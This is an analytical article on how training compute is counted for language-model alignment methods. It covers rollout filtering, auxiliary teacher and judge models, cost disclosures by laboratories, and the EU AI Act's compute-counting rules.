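Reinforcement learning discards rollouts too. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, drops groups in which every response got the same reward, because the policy learns nothing from them, and keeps sampling new prompts until it has a full batch of useful groups. This makes each update more effective, so DAPO looks efficient on a plot of accuracy against training steps, but such a plot doesn't count the discarded rollouts.

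*RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a rival method, POPO, which fills the gaps in each batch with useful groups from recent steps instead of generating more. The table gives results and running times on eight GPUs for Countdown, a number puzzle, and for geometry problems with diagrams.

| Task and method | Rollouts | Hours | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
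| Countdown, GRPO | 205,000 | 2.8 | 51.6 |
| Countdown, DAPO | 877,000 | 5.6 | 61.5 |
| Countdown, POPO | 205,000 | 3.2 | 60.4 |
| Geometry, GRPO | 492,000 | 6.8 | 44.9 |
| Geometry, DAPO | 1,438,000 | 11.2 | 50.6 |
| Geometry, POPO | 492,000 | 6.8 | 50.0 |

POPO scored within about a point of DAPO while using 23% as many rollouts on Countdown and 34% as many on geometry. Mao and colleagues give 30% as the typical figure. On mathematics problems the two methods were equally accurate, and POPO took 16 hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 30 for DAPO.

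A discarded rollout takes much less compute than one that reaches the update, so using 30% of the rollouts can take more than 30% of the compute. DAPO uses 2N FLOPs per token on rollouts it drops and 10N on those it keeps. If responses are equally long, POPO would use about 60% of DAPO's FLOPs on Countdown and 72% on geometry. The measured times, 57% and 61% of DAPO's, are closer to these figures than to the rollout counts.

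When Mao and colleagues reused old groups drawn at random from a store ten times as large, training collapsed because many of the groups came from a policy too different from the current one. They also tried choosing groups by how far the policy had moved since generating them. This was about as accurate as taking the most recent groups, but it raised the running time from 3.2 to 4.8 hours.

### Selecting problems before training

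A team can also look for useful problems before training. Sudalairaj and colleagues had their 7-billion-parameter model attempt each problem eight times. It failed every attempt at 37.6% of the problems, and they found another 9.1% too easy. Setting these aside left 7,525 of 14,116 problems, although they mixed a tenth of the unsolved ones back in.

They attribute 10.4 EFLOP of their saving over DAPO to this filtering. That is 47% of DAPO's total, the same as the share of problems they removed, so they appear to have counted every rollout on those problems at the full training rate of 12N per token. But DAPO drops groups with identical rewards after generating them, which takes only 2N per token, so the real saving is probably smaller.

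Filtering alone also lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, to 27.5% from 29.8% for DAPO on the full set. Accuracy rose to 31.0% only when Sudalairaj and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts per problem and ordered the problems from easy to hard. Repeating the selection after one pass through the data took more compute and lowered accuracy to about 25%, while keeping the original selection raised it to about 32%. The second selection removed the easy problems, which were apparently still useful.

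*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) selects problems by their gradients, the directions in which training on them would move the policy's parameters. It compares each candidate's gradient with the average gradient on a small set of trusted problems and keeps the candidates that match best. In the standard setting, the policy generates 16 responses to each of 5,120 candidates and up to 200 trusted problems, and the software runs a backward pass on each response. The policy is then trained on the best 1,280 candidates, with 128 responses each.

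Yang and colleagues report that selection uses about 65% as much compute as the updates. This comparison overstates the method's overhead because it leaves out the compute for generating the training responses, which any GRPO run needs. Including it increases the denominator by a third and lowers the overhead to about 52%.

The count also leaves out the judge, a 72-billion-parameter model that provided all the rewards for policies of at most 8 billion parameters. If the judge processed the full responses, it used 144 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 64 billion for the largest policy to generate and train on them. Including the judge would leave the relative overhead of selection at 52%, because every response must be judged, whether it is used for selection or training. But it would more than triple the total compute, most of it used by the judge.

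Whether the selection is worthwhile depends on the data. When Yang and colleagues replaced the rewards for half the problems with coin flips, GradAlign averaged 44.4% on competition problems, compared with 37.2% for random selection. On a large set of ordinary web problems, GradAlign averaged 47.1% over several tests and random selection averaged 45.0%. Both methods ran for the same number of steps, so random selection used less compute. More compute might not have helped it, however, because its mathematics accuracy on the web data began to fall after 120 steps.

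A selection rule that uses less compute can harm training. One such rule, which favors problems the policy solves about half the time, mostly selected the coin-flip problems because their random rewards made them indistinguishable from problems of medium difficulty. The resulting model averaged only 15.2%.

### Auxiliary models of unequal strength

Two methods can use the same number of FLOPs even though one gets much more help from a better auxiliary model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that this had distorted a whole line of research. Many papers had fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it further on preferences from GPT-4, and credited the improvement to learning from feedback, even though GPT-4 was also a stronger model than GPT-3.5.

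To separate the two explanations, Sharma and colleagues trained several base models on the same prompts in different ways. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers followed by DPO on GPT-4's preferences usually beat fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone, often by more than 10 points in win rate. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, with no feedback stage, matched or beat the two-stage method for every base model. GPT-4 also judged the final comparison, using the same instructions it had used to label the training pairs, which should have favoured the feedback method. Repeating the experiment with Claude instead of GPT-4 gave similar results.

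When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, the feedback stage brought little or no improvement but still added compute. GPT-4 wrote an answer to every prompt, as it did for plain fine-tuning, and then judged a pair of responses for 90% of the prompts. The student wrote the other response in each pair and went through a DPO run.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a preference label can take more compute than an answer, because the judge has to read two responses. With a 100-token prompt and 500-token responses, a label requires processing 1,100 tokens and an answer requires 600. The label therefore uses more FLOPs, but the answer takes longer to produce and usually costs more. At $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the label would cost $0.0011 and the answer $0.0026.

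They suggest that feedback added so little because the student's own responses were poor. Preferences can only reinforce good responses that are already in the data, whereas a strong teacher supplies them directly. The base model also mattered. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached a win rate of 71.1% when it learned from preferences over its own responses, and 68.5% when the responses came from a weaker Llama model. The Llama model reached only 47.6% even with Mistral's responses.

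Later work suggests that the auxiliary model's strength matters less when it only labels. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) used a model with 125 million parameters to provide feedback for students with 1.3 to 13 billion. The students did about as well as with human feedback, or better, and changing the size of the labelling model made little difference. A small model trained for the task could even supervise better than GPT-4 with only a prompt. Reading a response with the 125-million-parameter model takes about 1% of the FLOPs that the largest student would need. All the students belonged to OPT, a model family from 2022, so it is uncertain whether such a small model could judge the responses of a much better policy. Geng and colleagues' results with preference pairs from small Qwen models also suggest that the auxiliary model's strength matters less.

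A model's size is a poor measure of its capability. Setlur and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with partial solutions from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Llama was larger but less capable, so each attempt took more compute per token and was less likely to succeed. Its solutions also improved Qwen less than Qwen's solutions had improved Llama. A FLOP count would include the extra compute but would not show that the resulting data was worse.

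A comparison should name the auxiliary models, count their FLOPs, and include a baseline that uses the strongest of them in the simplest way. For example, if a new method uses a strong model as a judge, the baseline can fine-tune on that model's answers, using the same total compute.

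## What papers and laboratories report

The auxiliary models were small enough to ignore when OpenAI published compute figures for aligning GPT-3 in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, gives 4.9 petaflop/s-days for fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter model, 60 for PPO training, and 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 86.4 EFLOP.) The two alignment stages together took about 5,600 EFLOP, 1.8% of the pretraining compute. OpenAI gave no separate figure for the reward model, but the reward and value models had only 6 billion parameters each, so by the PPO formula they used under 3% of the PPO loop's compute. People wrote the example responses and ranked the model's outputs, so most of the data cost was wages.

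Many papers still report only the policy's training run. Leaving out the rest hardly mattered for InstructGPT. Models have since taken over much of the writing and grading from people, and a teacher or judge may be many times larger than the policy, so the unreported compute can now be most of the total.

### A survey of distillation papers

Liu and colleagues surveyed 406 papers on on-policy distillation, posted between October 2025 and August 2026, to see how they measured compute. Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, read every paper in full and had to support each classification with a quotation. A second run of the same model reread the papers that had a separate teacher and mentioned GRPO, without seeing the first run's classifications.

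| Filter | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All papers on on-policy distillation | 406 |
| The teacher is a separate model, at least as large as the student | 170 |
| The paper runs GRPO or a variant as a baseline | 70 |
| The paper claims that distillation takes less compute than GRPO | 3 |
| The paper supports this claim with FLOPs | 0 |

The last three papers use other measures. REOPOLD reports GPU-hours, running time, training steps and rollouts. f-OPD reports GPU-hours, throughput and the share of programming tasks solved. Near-Policy Distillation reports running time and steps, but it mainly compares two forms of distillation and uses GRPO only as a later stage. Liu and colleagues found that other papers reporting such savings gave the two methods different numbers of rollouts per prompt, or didn't state them.

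Because of the order of the filters, a paper that measured FLOPs and found GRPO ahead would have dropped out at the fourth row. The zero therefore means that no paper in the collection had a FLOP-based win for distillation, which is slightly weaker than showing that nobody had made the comparison. Liu and colleagues say separately that they know of no earlier systematic comparison at matched FLOPs.

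### What papers leave out

Some papers compare methods using compute counts that cover only part of the training loop. Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, compare ways of generating rollouts for diffusion language models at a matched budget of 100 EFLOP. The budget excludes computing the rewards, and they say it isn't the total training compute. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) compares an evolution strategy with GRPO for training agents, and excludes the compute for running the agents' environments. It reports that the evolution strategy used about half as many FLOPs as GRPO on two tasks. This figure follows Gan and Isola's count, which leaves out GRPO's separate generation pass. Including that pass would bring GRPO to 10N FLOPs per token and lower the fraction to 40%.

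Leaving reward computation out of the count makes little difference if a short program checks the answers, but a model that grades them can take a noticeable share of the training time. In *SetGRPO* (2026), the grader takes 18 of the 82 seconds in an ordinary GRPO step. The paper's own method adds 21 seconds, or 26%. Leaving the grader out of both totals would raise that increase to 33%.

Papers often report a closed teacher model's usage in a different unit from the student's compute. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang and colleagues report FLOPs for the student, a web-browsing model, but only the number of calls to its teacher, GPT-4o. On a stream of 125 browser tasks, ordinary DPO used 16.7 PFLOP and 87 calls, while their method used 8.5 PFLOP and 65 calls. The PFLOP figures cover training the student and using it to score the teacher's examples.

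In each call, GPT-4o works through a whole browsing task. If it has 50 billion active parameters, its compute would match the student's total at only 1,300 tokens per call, and a single web page can easily be longer than that. Student compute is therefore probably the smaller part of the total. It fell by 52% on average, while calls to the teacher fell by 23%.

*SEVA* (2026), a paper on a model that checks whether sources support a claim, lists about 130 GPU-hours for its pipeline but puts a dash beside the test cases that GPT-4o-mini generated. A reader adding up the column will count them as zero. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which uses a closed text encoder to spot unpromising rollouts and stop them early, handles missing information better. The encoder's size is unknown, so the paper gives a range for the saving. Assuming the encoder is as large as the 8-billion-parameter policy lowers the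 saving by only 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points.

Reported totals also tend to exclude the compute used to produce existing data. In their comparison of training pipelines, Limozin and colleagues count only the compute for training on expert-written solutions, at 6N per token, because the run doesn't have to generate them. LUFFY, one of the mixed methods they evaluate, uses 0.86 PFLOP per problem for seven rollouts and 0.18 for training on one expert solution of about 4,200 tokens. If a model with 37 billion active parameters wrote the solution, writing it took another 0.31 PFLOP. Including that compute probably wouldn't change their ranking, since the winning pipeline also fine-tunes on expert solutions.

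*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 11,849 GPU-hours for a large set of DPO experiments on existing preference datasets. The total includes evaluation, which took about 29% of the GPU-hours, but excludes supervised fine-tuning and jobs that crashed or that the team cancelled.

Making the data can take longer than any of the training that follows. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) trains Qwen3 models to be safer and reports that GRPO uses the most compute of any step in its pipeline. A GRPO run on the 4-billion-parameter model took 17 to 19 hours, but generating the data, including repeated attempts and passes by a judge, took 3 to 5 days for each model size. A version that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's API finished in 1 to 2 days. That time depended on Anthropic's rate limits, so it is a poor measure of how much compute the model used.

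Some papers disclose an exclusion clearly enough for the reader to correct for it. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) leaves a six-hour batch of initial rollouts out of each run's time because several runs share the batch, but lists it separately. In *A Model Can Help Itself*, Li and colleagues estimate that a round of GRPO takes 8.9 to 10.3 times as much compute as a round of their self-training method, and they state that this is not a matched-compute comparison.

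Leaving compute out of the count can also favour the baseline. *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) compares training methods after equal numbers of GPU-hours, but for the baseline that does fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, it counts only the reinforcement learning hours. The paper separately compares total GPU-hours and reports that its own method needed fewer.

### Papers that count more

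Counting the hardware reserved for auxiliary models takes little effort and can change the total considerably. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains a model to summarise its work so far, while a frozen model scores each summary by trying to continue from it. The mathematics run took 18 GPU-hours on three GPUs, one of which ran the frozen model. Counting only the two training GPUs would have given 12 GPU-hours.

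*Range-GRPO* (2026) counts the time spent preparing a reward model as well as the time spent training with it. Its own method trained in 16.3 hours on four GPUs, including the time for its judge. A rival method with a reward model trained in about 16.4 hours on five GPUs, but preparing the reward model took another 2.6 hours, bringing the total to 19.0. Comparing only the training times would have made the two methods look almost identical and hidden the rival's fifth GPU.

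A breakdown by stage is more useful than a total because readers can replace the parts that differ in their own case. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) lists training, rollouts and rewriting separately, in both GPU-hours and EFLOP. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the paper's own method took 1.6 GPU-hours for the exploratory rollouts and 2.1 for the update. With a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, it took 9.9 and 4.1. Reporting only the update time would have left out 43% of the total for the Qwen3 model and 71% for the Olmo 3 model.

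*Search-E1* (2026) trains a model to answer questions with a search engine, alternating GRPO with self-distillation. The full run took 17.4 hours, compared with 3.5 for an ordinary GRPO baseline. It included training steps that the team later discarded and 4.9 hours of generating extra rollouts to find good examples. The additional training could by itself explain the method's higher accuracy, so the team also ran GRPO for the same number of steps. That run took 11.8 hours and peaked at 42.7% accuracy before declining, while the new method reached 44.0%. The new method still ran 1.47 times as long, but the decline suggests that more GRPO wouldn't have closed the gap. According to the paper, some rival methods used teacher-generated data or other outside supervision, which their reported training times don't include.

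Methods given the same FLOP budget can still take different amounts of time to run. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives two versions of GRPO the same compute budget, although one of them uses an extra pass to score 24 candidate responses in each round. The paper also reports that, across nine settings, the version with the extra scoring took between 5% less and 17% more time than the other.

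Fewer papers report compute totals for a whole project. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), which describes training models to avoid inventing code that doesn't exist, estimates a total of about 1,100 H100-hours, including failed jobs and preliminary runs left out of the paper. It lists generating training data as one of the two main uses of compute, with about 2.5 million requests of 4,000 input tokens each. A reader can estimate the FLOPs for these 10 billion input tokens by assuming a size for the models that processed them.

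### What laboratories disclose

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains the best-known cost breakdown for a reasoning model. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, then trained R1 in several stages using curated data. The paper's cost table converts GPU time to dollars at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
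| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

This is more complete than many papers' accounts. It includes part of the build cost by counting R1-Zero, which was a step towards R1. A report on the final model alone would have given $82,000. The account also lists the data separately. DeepSeek generated several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept the correct ones, ending with about 805,000 examples that averaged 5,355 tokens. Generating the kept text once with a model that has 37 billion active parameters would take about 320 EFLOP, roughly 2% of what 5,000 GPU-hours could provide at peak speed. Rejected responses and slow generation presumably account for much of the rest.

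The table's $294,000 total for R1 excludes the base model, DeepSeek-V3, whose training cost $5.576 million by the usual conversion, 19 times as much. It also excludes the pilot experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-parameter model with older GPUs. The total therefore understates the cost of producing a model like R1.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 805,000 examples. The report gives their base models and learning rates but not their compute. By the 6N rule, one pass through the data with all six models takes about 3,400 EFLOP, so DeepSeek's two or three passes took 7,000 to 10,000 EFLOP. At 40% of peak speed, that is 5,000 to 7,000 GPU-hours, which is under 5% of the published total and far less than the teacher took.

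*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports time instead of a single price, on the grounds that time gives a more representative view of the resources needed. From the start of training to evaluation, the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs. Pretraining and its later stages took about 47 days, including restarts after crashes, and post-training (fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning) took about 9.

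The reported price is $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour for the whole cluster. On the same basis, post-training cost about $440,000. This is an upper limit, because individual jobs often used only part of the cluster. For example, the first 9.5 days of pretraining used 512 GPUs.

The account of post-training that Lambert reproduces in his textbook shows why it's hard to say where a final run begins. The team ran every stage several times to find good settings, and evaluating checkpoints took a larger share of the compute than in pretraining. A full search over DPO learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job, but unstable hardware stretched it over several days. The final reinforcement learning runs took about 5 days, including at least one lost to instability.

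The team later continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1. That adds about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000, which the $2.75 million doesn't include. The team also spent the 56 days applying a recipe it had already worked out. Lambert estimates that developing a post-training recipe can take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 53,000 GPU-hours for the training stages that led to the released model. Supervised fine-tuning took 17,205 of that total, and the released reinforcement learning run took 763. The paper states that these figures exclude discarded runs, retries, ablations and the compute for translating training data. A team copying the finished recipe could plan around them after adding the compute for translation, but they don't show how much compute the whole project used.

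Laboratories disclose less about the specialist teachers that several of them merge into one model. According to Liu and colleagues, the reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 present the merging as an engineering choice and don't compare it with an alternative at matched compute. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether the specialists saved compute or added to it. In the Salesforce experiments, training the specialists took over 90% of the pipeline's total compute.

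Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey of how recent models use distillation, shows that the amount of missing compute probably varies a lot. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained a separate expert for each domain, using supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Nemotron 3 Ultra has more than ten specialist teachers, each with its own training pipeline. GLM-5 uses one of its own earlier checkpoints as the teacher, to recover abilities that faded during later training, so the teacher needed no separate training. The article's only numerical comparison of compute is Qwen3's one-tenth figure, which excludes the teacher's training.

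Model cards, the short documents published with a model's weights, can include the teacher's compute. Meta's card for Llama 3.2 (2024) has a column for it. Training the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models took 830,000 GPU-hours, and computing the teachers' probabilities took another 86,000. Meta used these probabilities in pretraining rather than alignment, but the same column would suit any distilled model. The teachers were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, whose own card lists 8.5 million GPU-hours for training the two. Readers can therefore calculate the total with or without the teachers' own training. They can't do this for Gemma 3, whose report, as quoted by Hugging Face, says only that post-training relies on distillation from "a large IT teacher" (instruction-tuned).

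### Low headline prices

In February 2025, news reports said that s1, a reasoning model from researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and other institutions, had cost less than $50 to train. That price covered one fine-tuning run, in which the team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with worked solutions, using 16 H100 GPUs for 26 minutes. The run took about 7 GPU-hours, or about $21 at $3 per GPU-hour.

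The solutions came from a Gemini model with visible reasoning. The team collected solutions to 59,000 problems and kept 1,000 of them. It also had two Qwen models attempt the problems, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet grading the answers, so that it could remove the easy ones. None of this is in the $50. The s1 run went through its data five times, so training took 30 FLOPs per parameter for every token in the final dataset. Generating 59 solutions for each one kept took 118. If all solutions were equally long,

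118 × (Gemini's active parameters) = 30 × 32 billion

gives about 8 billion active parameters as the break-even point. Google doesn't publish the model's size, but if it was larger than that, writing the solutions took more compute than training on them.

Selecting the data did make training much shorter. Training on all 59,000 solutions took 394 GPU-hours and worked only slightly better on most tests, so the team's result about data selection is valid and useful. The starting model also contributed a great deal, since it had been trained on trillions of tokens and already scored 26.7% on AIME 2024. The finished model reached 56.7%, partly because the team made it reason for longer. The $50 paid for the improvement between those scores, for someone who already had the base model and the solutions.

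The low cost of training DeepScaleR, a mathematics model, depends on an even longer chain of earlier models. Its developers report using 3,800 A100 GPU-hours, at a cost of about $4,500, for reinforcement learning on the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models. That starting model had been trained on data that DeepSeek produced for R1 using models built on DeepSeek-V3. Anyone who downloads the starting model can repeat the last step for about $4,500, but would otherwise first need a substitute for everything before it.

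Tables that compare training prices can combine figures obtained in different ways. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes DeepScaleR's price from its developers, copies an estimate for another model from a third paper, and estimates GPU-hours for Open-Reasoner-Zero from its public code. It converts other figures to prices at a cloud provider's current rates. The paper explains these methods and marks which baselines start from DeepSeek models. Differences of a few tens of percent in such a table mean little, but a hundredfold difference is probably real.

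### Why laboratories may report less

The table shows how some of these sources treat each type of cost. "No" means the published figure leaves the cost out, which may be reasonable for a general-purpose model that already existed.

| Source | Loop cost | Data cost | Build cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Yes | Mostly human work, not in the FLOPs | No separate figure |
| *When and What to Teach* | Student's training and scoring; teacher only as calls | Not separate, because the teacher works during training | No |
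| *Divergent Paths* | Yes, with a range for the encoder | Not needed | No |
| *Range-GRPO* | Yes, including the judge | No separate entry | Yes, for the rival's reward model |
| *Search-E1* | Yes, including discarded steps | Yes | Not needed, because the model teaches itself |
| *SEVA* | Yes | A dash for GPT-4o-mini | No |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Yes | Yes | R1-Zero but not DeepSeek-V3 |
| *Olmo 3* | Yes, including searches for settings | No separate entry | No separate entry |
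| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | Released runs only | Excludes translation | No separate entry |
| Llama 3.2 | Yes | Yes, the teachers' probabilities | On the teachers' own card |
| s1's headline price | Yes | No | No |

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and other details, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Any paper that uses such a model as a judge or teacher has the same gap in its compute count, however careful the rest of its accounting is.

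Laboratories may have other reasons, though they seldom state them. A company that sells its large models may see their training as a product expense rather than part of aligning a smaller model. Post-training also involves many repeated and abandoned jobs, often run by separate teams, so someone would have to decide which to include. A low price attracts attention, and a low compute total can affect a company's legal obligations, since some regulations base these on training compute.

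A laboratory may be justified in withholding FLOPs to keep its model size secret, but it can still say which auxiliary models it trained for a release and which it already had. DeepSeek needed only one column to report R1-Zero separately, and omitting R1-Zero would have cut the published cost of R1 by more than two thirds.

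## What regulators count

Regulators count training compute to identify powerful models. Models trained with more compute are usually more capable, and developers can estimate the compute before training starts, so regulators can use it to choose which models need scrutiny before anyone can test them. The European Union has published detailed counting rules that cover teachers, reward models and value models. These rules work fairly well for identifying powerful models, but they leave out much of what is needed to compare training methods.

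### The European Commission's guidelines

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is as capable as the most advanced models if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, or 10 million EFLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents, but can try to show that the presumption is wrong. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

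The Act itself refers only to the "cumulative" amount of compute. Recital 111, part of its explanatory preamble, gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what this includes. The detailed rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they aren't legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

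Developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOPs helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts toward it. The rules on synthetic data matter only for the higher threshold.

If a developer trains on model-written data that isn't public, it has to count every forward pass that generated the data, including discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer couldn't have selected the 10 without them. Developers also have to count the compute behind any existing weights they build into the model, whether they start from those weights or merge several models. For an aligned model, this includes the compute used to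 pretrain the base model.

Developers can leave out the compute used for:

- training a teacher for distillation
- training auxiliary models such as reward models and value models
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluating the model or searching for ways to make it misbehave
- research that helps only by teaching people something, including failed experiments in generating data
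- recomputing activations to save memory

Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. The last item refers to software that discards intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculates them for the backward pass. GRPO recomputes log-probabilities in a separate pass, which the annex doesn't mention.

The exemptions for teachers and reward models cover only their training. When a teacher scores a student's rollouts, its forward passes contribute to the student's capabilities, so the general rule probably counts them, although the Commission gives no example of this. On this reading, the count for on-policy distillation is still the full 10S + 2T FLOPs per token. The count for PPO excludes only the 6V for updating the value model, which lowers it from 22N to 16N when all four models are the same size.

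Developers may use any estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, and they have to document their assumptions. That margin is reasonable for deciding whether a model is near 10^25 FLOPs, but too wide for most comparisons between alignment methods, where one method's advantage may be smaller than 30%.

### Revisions and a conflicting legal reading

An earlier draft, the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* from the Commission's AI Office (April 2025), was stricter. It presumed approximations to be valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%, and it did not exempt the training of teacher models or reward models.

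The European Commission's website still offered the July 2025 version of the guidelines in May 2026. The threshold has drawn more criticism than the counting rules. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOPs within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The EU amended the AI Act itself in 2026 to deal with problems such as missing technical standards. As of October, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament Research Service's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025).

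One law firm's summary seems to contradict the exemption for teachers. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the total for a distilled or quantized version of a large model must include the FLOPs that created the original. This matches the annex's rule for quantized models, which reuse the original's weights, stored with fewer bits. For distilled models, however, the annex exempts the FLOPs that created the teacher, even when the teacher legally counts as the same model as the student.

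DLA Piper may have had a different part of the guidelines in mind. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as a single model, and it mentions distillation as a technique that makes models hard to separate. A provider that distils its own large model therefore can't necessarily avoid its duties by calling the small model new. The firm's conclusion may be right in such cases, but it concerns which duties apply and doesn't change how to add up the FLOPs.

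### The Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues, whose study for the Joint Research Centre also estimated the compute for Tülu 3's DPO step, propose a different test. It has two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

A computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question is about reuse, because inputs made for one model at one moment are of little value for training another. The example given is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOPs, and training on the move took about 10^11, so counting only the training would miss over 99% of the total. The search counts because the positions it produced depended on how well the program played at that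 point.

In alignment, the test includes rollouts and the passes that a frozen teacher or reward model makes over them, but not the training of those models. Erben and colleagues considered counting that training too, but concluded that it would be exceptionally difficult to work out how much the compute spent on an auxiliary model improves the data it produces. They would, however, count the training of both models when two models learn from each other during training. This seems to cover PPO's value model, since it learns from the policy's rollouts and its predictions shape the policy's updates, but the Commission exempts the value model's updates.

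Under the study's 20% rule, developers wouldn't have to track minor operations in detail if these together took less than 20% of the training compute, unless the authority asked them to. The figure is based on the error in estimating training compute. Erben and colleagues compared two estimates for each of 23 models, one based on hardware use and one on parameters and tokens, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Taking the geometric mean of the two reduces the likely error to about 18%, which they rounded up to 20%.

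Alignment compute often falls below the 20% limit. For InstructGPT, it was 1.8% of pretraining compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, though DeepSeek's own cost table implies about 5%. The rule could therefore exempt all of alignment, including every auxiliary model, from detailed tracking. That is tolerable for classifying a model, but the resulting count can't be used to compare two ways of aligning it.

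Erben and colleagues' test conflicts with the Act over synthetic data. Under the test's second question, generating a fixed dataset doesn't count because the dataset can train many models. But Recital 111 explicitly includes synthetic data generation. Erben and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but don't resolve it. The Commission's final text follows the recital for private data and exempts public data.

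### Can developers track synthetic data?

Some in industry wanted to drop synthetic data from the count altogether. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a response in the German parliament's lobby register to the draft guidelines, argues that developers rarely train on all the synthetic data they generate, and that isolating the compute used to generate the part they do train on is "technically infeasible".

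This objection is weaker against the final rules. Because discarded samples count, a developer needs to know only how much text its models generated for the purpose, not which parts it kept. Logs of tokens and model sizes would be enough for an estimate within 30%. Estimating is harder when several models share a dataset or when a developer buys data from another company. In its draft, the AI Office accepted that a buyer may not know how many samples the seller rejected and proposed allowing reasonable estimates.

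### Casper, Bailey and Schreier's principles

The widest count comes from Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They want rules that developers can't easily game, and propose seven principles:

1. Count all the technical costs and compute that a project uses on the way to the final system.
2. Leave out the cost of existing resources that are openly available.
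3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require an itemized report that others can audit.
6. Set separate thresholds for money and compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

Their first principle is meant to close what they call the "distillation loophole", in which a developer trains a powerful teacher, distils it into a student and reports only the student's compute. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from an R1 model, though its widely quoted budget of about $6 million leaves out that model's training. The principle is sound, but the example is weaker than it looks, because including the teacher would raise the budget by only about 5% if it cost about as much as the published R1.

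The second principle has an exception for resources that the developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and leave the compute used to train it out of the total. The Commission has no such exception for synthetic data, so a developer may be able to lower its count by publishing a dataset.

The third principle would exempt some alignment training, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues don't want rules to discourage safety work, but they would require developers to show that the exempt work doesn't also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues advise against this kind of exemption because safety and capability are so hard to separate. Much alignment training aims at both, so only part of it would qualify even under Casper and colleagues' rule.

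The table compares the three approaches. "Probably" marks cases that follow from the general rule but that the source doesn't address directly.

| Compute | European Commission, 10^25 test | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's passes over rollouts | Probably counts | Counts | Counts |
| Training the teacher | Exempt | Exempt if the teacher is frozen | Counts, unless the teacher is an open resource |
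| Training a reward model | Exempt | Exempt if the reward model is frozen | Counts, unless it is an open resource |
| Updating PPO's value model | Exempt | Probably counts | Counts |
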